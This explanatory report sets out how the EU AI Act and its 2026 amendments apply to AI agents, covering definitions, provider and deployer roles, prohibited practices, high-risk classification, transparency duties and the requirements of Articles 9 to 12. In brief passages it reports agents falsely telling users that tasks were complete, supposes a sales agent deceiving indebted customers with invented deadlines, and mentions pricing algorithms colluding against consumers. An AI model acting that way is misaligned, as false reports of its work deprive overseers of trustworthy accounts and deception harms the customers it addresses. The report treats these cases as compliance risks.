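# How the EU AI Act applies to AI agents: system requirements, harmonised standards and general-purpose model obligations

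## What the AI Act regulates and where agents fit

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its main rules take effect in stages up to August 2028. It binds companies and public bodies, inside and outside the EU, that put AI on the EU market or use it there. It does not cover purely military, defence and national security systems, or research before a product's release. The Act does not define AI agents or set separate rules for them. This report uses the term for AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal by calling external tools.

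A small software company might build an office assistant around a large language model licensed from a bigger developer, and connect the model to an accountancy firm's email, calendar and client database. When an employee of the firm asks the assistant to move Thursday's client meetings to the following week, the model breaks the request into steps. The surrounding software looks up the clients, finds free slots in the calendar and emails them proposed times, without anyone approving the individual messages. It then feeds the replies back to the model, which generates the next step.

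In the product the accountancy firm bought, the Act applies separately to the language model and to the AI system (the agent) that the software company made out of it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance study written before the 2026 amendments, explains that Chapter V governs the model and places duties on its developer. Chapter III governs the agent if its use counts as high-risk, and places duties on the company that supplies it and the organisation that uses it.

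### The agent as an AI system

The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, divides Article 3(1)'s definition of an AI system into seven elements. It follows the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind courts or companies. The office assistant plainly meets one element, being machine-based, so the other six need a closer look.

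The system must operate with some autonomy. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the Commission excludes only systems that work solely under full manual human control. An assistant that sends emails unprompted meets this requirement, and so does one that asks for confirmation before each email, because the model still works out on its own whom to write to and what to propose.

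Adaptiveness is optional under the Act's definition, since a system "may" show it after deployment. Nannini and colleagues find it in an agent's accumulated memory and in its adjustment to feedback. Recital 12 of the Act refers to self-learning, and a model with fixed weights may not be learning in that sense when it rereads its own notes. This doubt doesn't affect whether an agent meets the definition, because a system without any adaptiveness can still be an AI system.

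The objectives may be explicit, like the employee's typed request, or implicit in the way the system behaves. The requirement that the system infer from its input how to generate outputs does more to separate AI systems from other software. The language model meets this requirement when it turns a vague request into a sequence of tool calls. A script that shifts every Thursday appointment by seven days, under rules that a programmer wrote in full, does not infer, and recital 12 excludes such software.

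Article 3(1) also refers to outputs, such as content (a drafted email) and decisions (a chosen slot), that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Changing a calendar and a database does that. Nannini and colleagues regard the clause about influencing environments as the one that captures the difference between agents and models that only produce text. It separates the two less clearly than they suggest, because it requires only that outputs *can* influence an environment, and a chatbot's advice can do so too. The definition therefore covers agents but does not distinguish them from other AI systems.

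According to Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025), the Commission applies the definition of an AI system across the system's whole life, so a system can meet it even though some elements may appear only while a company builds it or only while customers use it.

### The model inside it

Article 3(63), as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies however the developer distributes the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. The licensed language model in the office assistant fits the definition because it could also be used in a coding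 tool or a translation service.

Adding further components turns a model into a system. Recital 97 gives a user interface as an example, and an agent also has tool connections, stored memory and permissions. If the office assistant can also write reports and analyse spreadsheets, it may be a "general-purpose AI system" under Article 3(66), which means a system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes. It would still be a system and have the duties that apply to systems.

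The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act, says that agents are "not a separate category" and that the definitions in Articles 3(1) and 3(63) "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission adds that an agent "typically" contains at least one GPAI model, but that it is difficult to be more definite because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software. An agent that ran on a narrow, single-task model would only be an AI system, and Chapter V would not apply. The Commission also calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

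It is hard to dispute that the Act covers agents, but there is disagreement about how well it fits them. Nannini and colleagues report that much of the legal literature finds the Act's assumptions under strain, because it presupposes discrete products, stable risks and fixed roles, while agents adapt, delegate and act through chains of tools. Nannini and colleagues themselves regard the lack of a separate category for agents as a deliberate choice that spares the legislature from rewriting its definitions whenever architectures change.

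The 2026 amendments kept to that choice. *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which sets the old and new wording side by side, shows no change to either definition. The amendments did add the phrase "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a new Annex XIV, as an example of emerging technology. But the annex only lists codes for describing which kinds of AI an independent assessment body is competent to examine, and it attaches no duties to agents.

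### Who is who

Duties under the Act depend on a company's role. A provider develops an AI system or a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

In the example, the large developer is the provider of the model and the software company is the provider of the agent. The Act also calls the software company a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system. The accountancy firm is the deployer. An employee who uses a private subscription to rearrange her own holidays is neither a provider nor a deployer.

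One company can hold several roles. A developer that sells an agent built on its own model is the provider of both the model and the agent. A bank that builds an agent for its back office is the agent's provider as well as its deployer, because "putting into service" includes supply for one's own use.

### The chapters an agent provider meets

Chapter I mostly covers scope and definitions, but it gives providers and deployers of every AI system one duty, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

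Chapter II bans certain practices outright, whatever an agent's purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. For agents, the Commission highlights manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and says providers may have to build in safeguards against both at the design stage.

Chapter III, on high-risk systems, is the longest and most demanding part of the Act. Many agents fall outside it, because whether it applies depends on what the agent is used for. For example, software that is probably out of scope as a scheduling assistant for accountants is covered if it is sold to rank job applicants.

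Chapter IV consists of Article 50, on transparency. It applies to agents that interact with people or generate content, as most do. Its requirements apply in addition to the high-risk rules.

Chapter V sets obligations for providers of GPAI models. For a company that licenses its model from one of them, the chapter's main effect is that the provider must give it technical information. The chapter is also relevant to agents because the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate it as a model with systemic risk, a status that carries heavier duties.

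Chapter IX covers what happens after release, from the provider's own monitoring and incident reports to the powers of the authorities. Chapter XII sets the penalties. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text, lists the ceilings:

- EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices
- EUR 15 million or 3% for most other breaches by operators, with the same figures for providers of GPAI models
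- EUR 7.5 million or 1% for misleading information given to authorities

### A method from product safety

For high-risk systems, the Act uses the EU's long-standing method for regulating machines, toys and medical devices. The law states a required result, for example that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. European standards bodies then write technical standards on how to reach that result and how to test for it. Before the sale, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements; for some systems, an independent body has to do this. Afterwards, national authorities can inspect systems on the market and order corrections or a withdrawal.

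According to the European Commission's general questions and answers on the Act, the law sets "result-oriented requirements" and leaves the concrete technical solutions to standards and codes. The standards are voluntary, but a provider who follows one has a presumption of conformity once the EU has formally cited it.

The whole method depends on the intended purpose, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The maker of a lift or an infusion pump can write down its purpose and test against it. The same is true of the office assistant as long as its provider limits it to meetings and correspondence. Much of the difficulty with agents begins because each added tool lets the assistant do more that falls outside the description the provider assessed it against.

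The Act defines conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, so providers of GPAI models have no such procedure to complete before release. In place of finished standards, providers may sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, and use it to demonstrate compliance. The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

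### The AI Omnibus and the timetable

That regulation, known as the AI Omnibus, is also why older summaries of the Act give the wrong dates. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 in a larger package on digital law. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how the legislature split it off from the package and fast-tracked it to set new deadlines before the high-risk rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Parliament and Council reached a political agreement in May 2026 and adopted the text on 16 and 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

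The high-risk dates were postponed because the standards, the second step of the product-safety method, were not ready on time. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's August 2025 deadline for them. Guidance was also late, and many of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were not in place on time. According to the recitals of the AI Omnibus, keeping the original date would have raised compliance costs beyond what could be justified.

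This is an argument about cost and legal certainty. Standards are voluntary, and the requirements have been public since 2024, so a provider could in principle have complied by interpreting them on its own. Because of the delay, an agent that ranks job applicants can operate until December 2027 without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, though data protection and discrimination law still apply to it.

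The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended Articles 111 and 113.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI model providers (Chapter V); penalties (Chapter XII), except fines on model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules (Article 50); enforcement powers over GPAI models, including fines; enforcement of the prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy |
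| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 to mark their output (Article 50(2)) |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |
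| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Model providers had duties under Chapter V for a year before the Commission could fine them, because Article 113 made an exception for Article 101, which covers those fines (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The Commission gained that power on 2 August 2026. By late November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

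If a company launches an agent in 2026 on a model that came out in early 2025, Article 50 applies to the agent at once, but the model's provider has until August 2027, the deadline for older models, to bring its documentation into line. The prohibitions have no such grace period and, according to the European Commission, apply to all AI systems regardless of when they came onto the market.

The amended Article 113 sets new, fixed dates for the high-risk rules, with no further postponement if the standards are still missing in December 2027. Under Article 111, however, providers that lawfully place at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as its design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after that date, all the high-risk rules apply. An agent may soon lose this exemption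 if its provider replaces the underlying model every few months and keeps adding tools.

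## Which rules an agent's use triggers

A provider has to classify its agent before placing it on the market or putting it into service. The provider first checks whether Article 5 prohibits what the agent does. If not, it checks whether the agent is high-risk under Article 6, either through the product laws in Annex I or through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III. Whether or not the agent is high-risk, the provider also checks whether the transparency rules of Article 50 apply. If none of these rules apply, the provider has few duties under the Act beyond AI literacy.

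Suppose the software company from the earlier example sells its office assistant as two products. The accountancy firm buys a version that transcribes meeting recordings and emails the participants a summary with a list of agreed tasks. A retailer buys a version that ranks job applicants by comparing their CVs with the job description, then sends the recruiter the five best. Both versions use the same language model, planning software and email connection.

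The most detailed guidance on Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year, though it does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

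### Prohibited practices

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and the resulting decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, where this distorts their behaviour and makes significant harm likely.

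A lender might instruct a sales agent to increase sign-ups and let it try different messages. The agent could end up telling customers in debt that an offer expires tonight when it doesn't. Under both Article 5(1)(a) and Article 5(1)(b), it is enough that the system has the effect of distorting behaviour, even if the lender didn't intend it. It is less clear whether a deception that emerged from trial and error counts as "purposefully" deceptive under Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) does not contain that word, so it may be easier to enforce when the customers are in financial distress.

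Neither version of the office assistant comes close to manipulation, but an extra feature could bring the meeting version under another ban. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits systems that infer emotions from biometric data in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. An assistant that used participants' voices to report who was bored or angry would breach it. In the European Commission's view, inferring emotions from typed text does not rely on biometric data, so analysing the tone of the meeting's written chat would probably fall outside the ban.

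The AI Omnibus added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches them if the system's intended purpose is to generate or manipulate such material. It also breaches them if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaches them only by using a system to generate or manipulate such material.

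These bans affect ordinary agents that can call an image generator. The provider of such an agent has to check that the image tool's safeguards still work when the request comes from the agent's planning software rather than directly from a user. The European Union lists refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection as possible measures. A company that licenses its model from another provider usually cannot retrain it but can add filters around it.

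### Agents in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts or toys. Second, that product must require a conformity assessment by an independent body. The European Commission says the system need not be built into the product, so an agent that a manufacturer supplies later, as a software update or a remote service, can also be high-risk.

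Before the AI Omnibus, a safety component was a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The Omnibus kept both alternatives in Article 3(14) but specified that a component fulfils a safety function only if it is meant to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under Article 6(1b), this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

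Article 6(1b) makes the exclusion in Article 6(1a) much narrower than it appears from the terms "user assistance" and "automation", which describe what most agents are for. The European Commission's draft, which still quotes the old definition, contrasts two home heating systems. A system that optimises combustion in a gas appliance is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. A system that optimises heating schedules is not a safety component, because its failure means a cold house or a higher bill. Both classifications should stay the same under the new wording.

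The amendment may have made more difference where only property is at stake. Article 6(1b) refers to health and safety but not property. An agent that only optimises a process, and whose failure could ruin equipment but not hurt anyone, therefore seems to fall outside, although Article 3(14) still mentions property.

The AI Omnibus also narrowed the independent assessment condition. Under Article 6(1c), a product no longer meets it if assessment is required only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards assess its own product, but the European Commission says that choosing this option does not change the product's classification.

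The AI Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B of Annex I, so only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to AI in machinery. An agent that controls a robot arm can still be high-risk, but its detailed requirements will come from machinery law, which the Commission must supplement by August 2028.

### The uses listed in Annex III

Neither version of the office assistant is part of a regulated product, so whether it is high-risk depends on Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It gives an exhaustive list of specific uses within these areas, and a system can be high-risk under the annex only if its provider intends it for one of those uses.

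Point 4(a) covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission considers it enough that a system "appreciably influences" the decision. One of its examples, a tool that scores applicants and presents the "top 5 candidates" to recruiters, closely resembles the retailer's agent. Recruiters can override the tool, but it is still high-risk because they use its ranking as a primary input.

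The recruiters' freedom to override the tool does not take it out of Annex III. According to the Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system falls under the annex, because it does not change what the system is for. The same applies to agents that ask for confirmation before each action, a common precaution. The confirmation step may help the provider meet the high-risk requirements, but it does not remove them.

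The meeting version stays outside Annex III as long as it only records what happened. *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's reading of the draft, concludes that purely logistical, informational or retrospective workplace tools are likely to be out of scope or exempt. Point 4(b) does cover systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, or that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A summary may note that Maria agreed to handle the audit, but the assistant is probably high-risk if it scores how much each participant contributed, or gives Maria the audit because she has been the quickest in the past.

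Point 4(a) may also cover agents that are not usually considered recruitment software. It includes the selection of self-employed people, and the Commission gives the example of an online platform that ranks service providers for consumers who need help with various tasks. By the same logic, a personal assistant advertised for finding and booking a plumber might count as selecting a natural person for work. The Commission excludes systems that select between tender offers without in effect selecting the person behind them, but it is unclear whether this exclusion covers a household's search for a plumber.

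### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system that falls under Annex III if the system is intended for at least one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
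- a task that prepares for an assessment

These conditions identify systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision, and the European Commission interprets them narrowly. The Commission would exempt a tool that drafts a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen. The exemption no longer applies if the tool works out which qualifications the job needs, because those qualifications influence who gets hired.

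A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. The retailer's agent predicts how well people will do a job, which is profiling, so its provider cannot use the exemption, however little weight the recruiter gives to the ranking.

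The Commission treats a combination of tools as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. It explicitly includes agentic systems whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The provider therefore could not avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the agent into one tool that converts CVs into a common format, another that extracts qualifications and a third that scores them. This holds even though the conversion tool performs only a narrow procedural task on its own. Parts that are genuinely separable and do not feed into the decision can remain exempt.

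Another paragraph of the draft denies the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the combined system must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this paragraph could remove the exemption from a document-sorting tool merely because an agent calls it. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) interprets the draft as removing the exemption only where the combined system does not qualify for it. This interpretation fits the rest of the guidelines better, and the Commission could settle the point by adding a clause to the final version.

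A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before releasing the system, including why the system does not profile anyone, and register it in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. Paul Weiss reports that Parliament and Council kept it in a simplified form after the EU's data protection authorities objected. The meeting version of the assistant needs neither the documentation nor the registration, because both are required only for systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III.

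### Nine kinds of agent

Nannini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to nine common categories of agent. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the domain it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Its architecture matters little, since most agents consist of a language model that calls tools. The table gives only the part of their taxonomy that concerns the AI Act, but they also list duties under other laws, especially data protection law.

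| Agent category | Typical actions | Starting point under the AI Act | What would make it high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers queries, processes refunds | Article 50 | A role in credit or insurance decisions |
| HR and recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk (Annex III) | Already high-risk |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Article 50 | None listed |
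| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | None listed | Assessing creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Drafts outreach, manages campaigns | Article 50 | None listed |
| Research | Searches and summarises documents | Article 50 | Feeding into high-risk decisions |
| IT operations | Diagnoses faults, restarts services | None listed | Use in critical infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Suggests diagnoses, manages appointments | High-risk (Annex I) | Already high-risk |
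| Personal assistant | Manages email, books travel | Article 50 | None listed |

The categories are a useful starting point, but they are coarser than the law. In their table, Nannini and colleagues classify healthcare agents as high-risk "by definition", including agents that manage appointments, which is hardly a medical purpose. They add the necessary condition in the text, that the agent's intended purpose must make it a medical device.

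Other entries also have limits. Annex III covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so an agent that assesses only companies is not high-risk. Its insurance entry covers only life and health policies. An IT agent falls under the point on critical infrastructure only if it serves as a safety component in that infrastructure. A provider therefore needs to know more than the category an agent seems to fit. Nannini and colleagues recommend listing all the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

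Some agents trigger none of the rules discussed in this section. An agent that restarts a small company's servers, or one that matches invoices with orders and passes the figures on, can work without interacting with anyone or generating content. Such agents may be rare in practice, because most agents use a language model and eventually have it write a message or a report.

### Platforms sold for any purpose

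Many companies sell agents without a fixed job and let customers decide what the agents will do. Nannini and colleagues describe the provider's dilemma. The provider can exclude sensitive uses by contract and by technical means, or design the platform for the strictest rules that foreseeable uses would trigger.

A sentence in the terms of service is not always enough to exclude high-risk uses, because the provider's other materials also determine the intended purpose. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials. If the terms of service forbid use in recruitment but the website offers a template for screening CVs, the exclusion fails and the platform is high-risk.

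If a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will also treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, considers this "effectively" a presumption that multi-purpose systems are high-risk and thinks it may be a demanding standard. It notes that many providers openly advertise their products for human resources, recruitment or legal research.

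The presumption has some basis in the Act. A company that advertises an agent for any office task has arguably specified hiring as one of those tasks, and without the presumption, providers would benefit from being vague. But the intended purpose covers only what the provider specifies, and the Act treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as separate from that purpose. The legislature explicitly included foreseeable outcomes in the new prohibition on intimate material, but not in Article 6(2). A court might therefore accept the Commission's presumption for a product advertised for everything, but reject it for one advertised for a few harmless uses with no mention of others.

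A provider's exclusion of a foreseeable use is undermined if its own materials leave room for that use, but should hold if the provider states it consistently and some customers ignore it. Nannini and colleagues are stricter and consider foreseeable uses when classifying a system. The Act does require providers to assess foreseeable misuse, but under Article 9, which applies only to systems that are already high-risk. A customer who uses the platform for hiring despite a clear exclusion generally takes over the provider's duties.

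Technical limits would make an exclusion more convincing, though the draft does not require them. The software company could, for example, leave out the connection to applicant databases and have the meeting version refuse requests to compare candidates.

It also matters that the company sells two products. The Commission asks whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, which need not be the only purpose. If the company sold a single assistant to summarise meetings and rank applicants, the whole assistant would be high-risk, even for an accountancy firm that never used it for hiring.

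### When an agent writes to outsiders

Article 50 matters most for the emails that the original office assistant sent to the accountancy firm's clients. Under Article 50(1), the provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that they are informed that they are dealing with AI. This includes the clients, who did not choose the assistant and may not know that the firm uses one. They must receive this information clearly and no later than the first interaction, which for an email agent means in the first message.

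The duty falls on the software company, not on the accountancy firm. The company should probably build a notice into the first email to each new recipient and make it hard for its customers to switch off. The retailer's agent needs the same notice if it writes to applicants, in addition to meeting the high-risk requirements.

No notice is necessary if it is obvious that the other side is an AI system. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidelines on Article 50, obviousness is judged in context and by the standard of the average consumer, according to Paul Weiss. A notice buried in terms and conditions or in a menu is unlikely to be enough, and long or sensitive exchanges may need repeated reminders. When an email arrives from the accountant's own address, in her usual style, it is not at all obvious that an AI system wrote it.

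It is less clear whether Article 50(1) applies when the accountant reads and approves each draft before it goes out. Arguably, the client is then corresponding with her and the assistant is only a writing tool. That argument becomes weak if she approves fifty drafts with one click. The article refers to systems that interact "directly" with people but does not say how much human involvement makes the interaction indirect.

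Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that they come from AI. This applies to the emails whether or not a notice is necessary. Systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input are exempt. Correcting the grammar of the accountant's draft is therefore exempt, but writing a full message from a one-line instruction is not. A meeting summary is a borderline case because it preserves the meaning of the discussion in new text. Moving an appointment or changing a database entry probably requires no marking, since neither produces content of the listed kinds.

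Plain text is hard to mark because information attached to a file disappears when someone copies the words into another program. Paul Weiss reports that the Commission does not expect any single technique to meet all the criteria, so providers will have to combine several. A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling came out on 10 June 2026. Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission assesses whether following the code is adequate for compliance and can impose common rules if it is not.

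Under Article 50(4), deployers must themselves disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. If the accountancy firm lets the assistant publish articles about a tax reform on its website, the firm must label them. It can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, but this exception doesn't apply if the agent publishes without review.

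In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues criticised the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises GPAI models, for having published no guidance specifically on agents or autonomous tool use. That is no longer quite true for classification, because the Commission's May draft briefly discusses agentic systems by name. There is less evidence of such guidance on transparency. The July guidelines' standard for obviousness works for an agent that sends emails as well as for a chatbot. Paul Weiss's memo mentions no passage on agents in either the guidelines or the marking code, but it covers both documents in a few sentences and could easily have omitted one. The criticism would be fair if neither document explained how to inform a person who receives a message through someone else's account, or who only finds out later that two AI assistants arranged a meeting.

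## What the high-risk requirements demand of an agent

The agent that ranks job applicants for the retailer is high-risk, so the software company must make it comply with Articles 9 to 15 before selling it. Article 8(1) requires the company to consider the agent's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows few changes to these articles. None of them mentions agents or tools, so providers have to work out how the wording applies to software that acts in several steps.

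Under the AI Omnibus, these requirements will apply to the retailer's agent from 2 December 2027, although Nannini and colleagues described them in April 2026 as already binding. The retailer would do well to start well before the deadline, because several of the requirements affect how it builds the agent and are hard to meet once the agent is built.

Suppose the company has since extended the agent so that it also collects CVs from a mailbox, searches the web for applicants' professional profiles and emails rejections to everyone outside the top five.

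### Risk management (Article 9)

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the agent's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the agent as intended (Article 9(2)(a)). It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse (9(2)(b)) and any other risks shown by data collected after release (9(2)(c)), and adopt measures against them (9(2)(d)).

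For software that only scores CVs, the main risk is a wrong or discriminatory score. An agent adds the risks of each action it can take, and of combinations of actions. Reading the mailbox and sending a standard email are each fairly harmless, but an agent that can do both could send one applicant's CV to another. An agent with ten tools can make 100,000 different sequences of five tool calls, not counting variations in what it writes in each call, so no provider can examine them all. It is more practical to start from the worst outcomes, such as a leaked CV or a wrongful rejection, and work back to the tools that make them possible.

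Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. So if the software company could stop the agent from attaching files at all, it shouldn't merely warn recruiters that the agent sometimes attaches the wrong one. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act does not define the term and leaves the first judgement to the provider.

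Before release, the provider must test the agent against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it has set in advance (Article 9(8)). Agents need many test runs because the same request can lead to different sequences of steps. To show with 95% confidence that the agent emails the wrong person in at most one recruitment in 1,000, the provider would need roughly 3,000 simulated recruitments without an error, and they would have to resemble real recruitments. An error-free test of 1,000 would only rule out error rates above about 3 in 1,000.

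That resemblance is hard to achieve. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had an agent run a small vending business. An improved version did substantially better in Anthropic's offices in late 2025, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. Today's models are more capable, but a provider still cannot assume that good results in its own office will carry over to a customer's.

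Article 9(3) limits the risk-management process to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out unanticipated harms that emerge from real-world interactions. Their example is pricing algorithms at German petrol stations, which colluded to increase margins at consumers' expense.

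But Article 9(3) covers risks the provider can mitigate, whether or not it foresaw them, and Article 9(2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge only in use. A provider can also guard against unforeseen behaviour by limiting what an agent can do. The objection is stronger for harms that arise between several companies' agents, as with the petrol stations, because one provider's design choices may not be enough to prevent them.

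### Data and documentation (Articles 10 and 11)

Article 10 sets quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. The data must suit the agent's purpose, adequately represent the people it will assess, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible (Article 10(3)). The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination (Article 10(2)(f)).

The software company did not train the language model and probably cannot inspect the data behind it. Article 10(6) applies the criteria only to testing data if a system is developed without training models. An agent built on a licensed model arguably qualifies, although an authority could object that the agent still depends on a trained model. On either reading, the company is responsible for the CVs it uses to test the ranking. The new Article 4a, which replaced Article 10(5), allows the company to use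 data on applicants' health or ethnic origin under strict conditions if it needs the data to detect bias.

In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object that the Act's data rules assume a finite dataset that exists before release, whereas agents keep taking in new information. The Act treats that information separately, as input data. Article 26(4) requires the retailer to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only to the extent that the retailer controls the data.

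The retailer controls which mailbox the agent reads but has little control over which web profile the agent finds, and that profile may belong to someone else with the same name. Neither Article 10 nor Article 26(4) clearly covers this mistake, so the objection is partly right. The provider must still address the mistake under the general duties on risk management and robustness, and data protection law also applies.

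Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. The provider must prepare it before release, keep it up to date and, under Article 18, retain it for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. For an agent, the documentation should at least identify the model and its version, every tool and its permissions, what the agent stores in memory, and which actions need a person's approval. The documentation soon becomes inaccurate if developers can connect a new tool without updating it.

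### Logging (Article 12)

Under Article 12(1), a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically in logs throughout its lifetime. Article 12(2) requires it to record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after release and by the deployer. The Act prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19(1) and 26(6)).

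If software only scores CVs, a log entry with the CV, the score and the time may be enough. The retailer's agent sent a rejection email after reading a CV, searching the web, opening a profile and lowering a score. If the profile belonged to the wrong person, a log entry for the email alone will not reveal the mistake. The provider therefore needs to record each tool call with its input and result and link it to the original request. Nannini and colleagues also recommend recording which permissions the agent used and whether the user or the agent initiated the action.

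The log should come from the software that carries out the tool calls, because the model's own account may be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which deployed agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the underlying system showed they were not.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but still fail to support human oversight under Article 14. An authority might ask whether the recruiter could have prevented a particular rejection. It would then need to know when she saw the ranking, whether she could tell that a rejection was pending and how long she had to react, which a list of times and tool names would not show. The paper acknowledges that even a well-structured log can only provide evidence of oversight, not replace it.

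Detailed logs reduce applicants' privacy because they put personal data in another place. The provider can limit this by storing a reference to each CV instead of a copy and by restricting who can open the log.

### Instructions for the deployer (Article 13)

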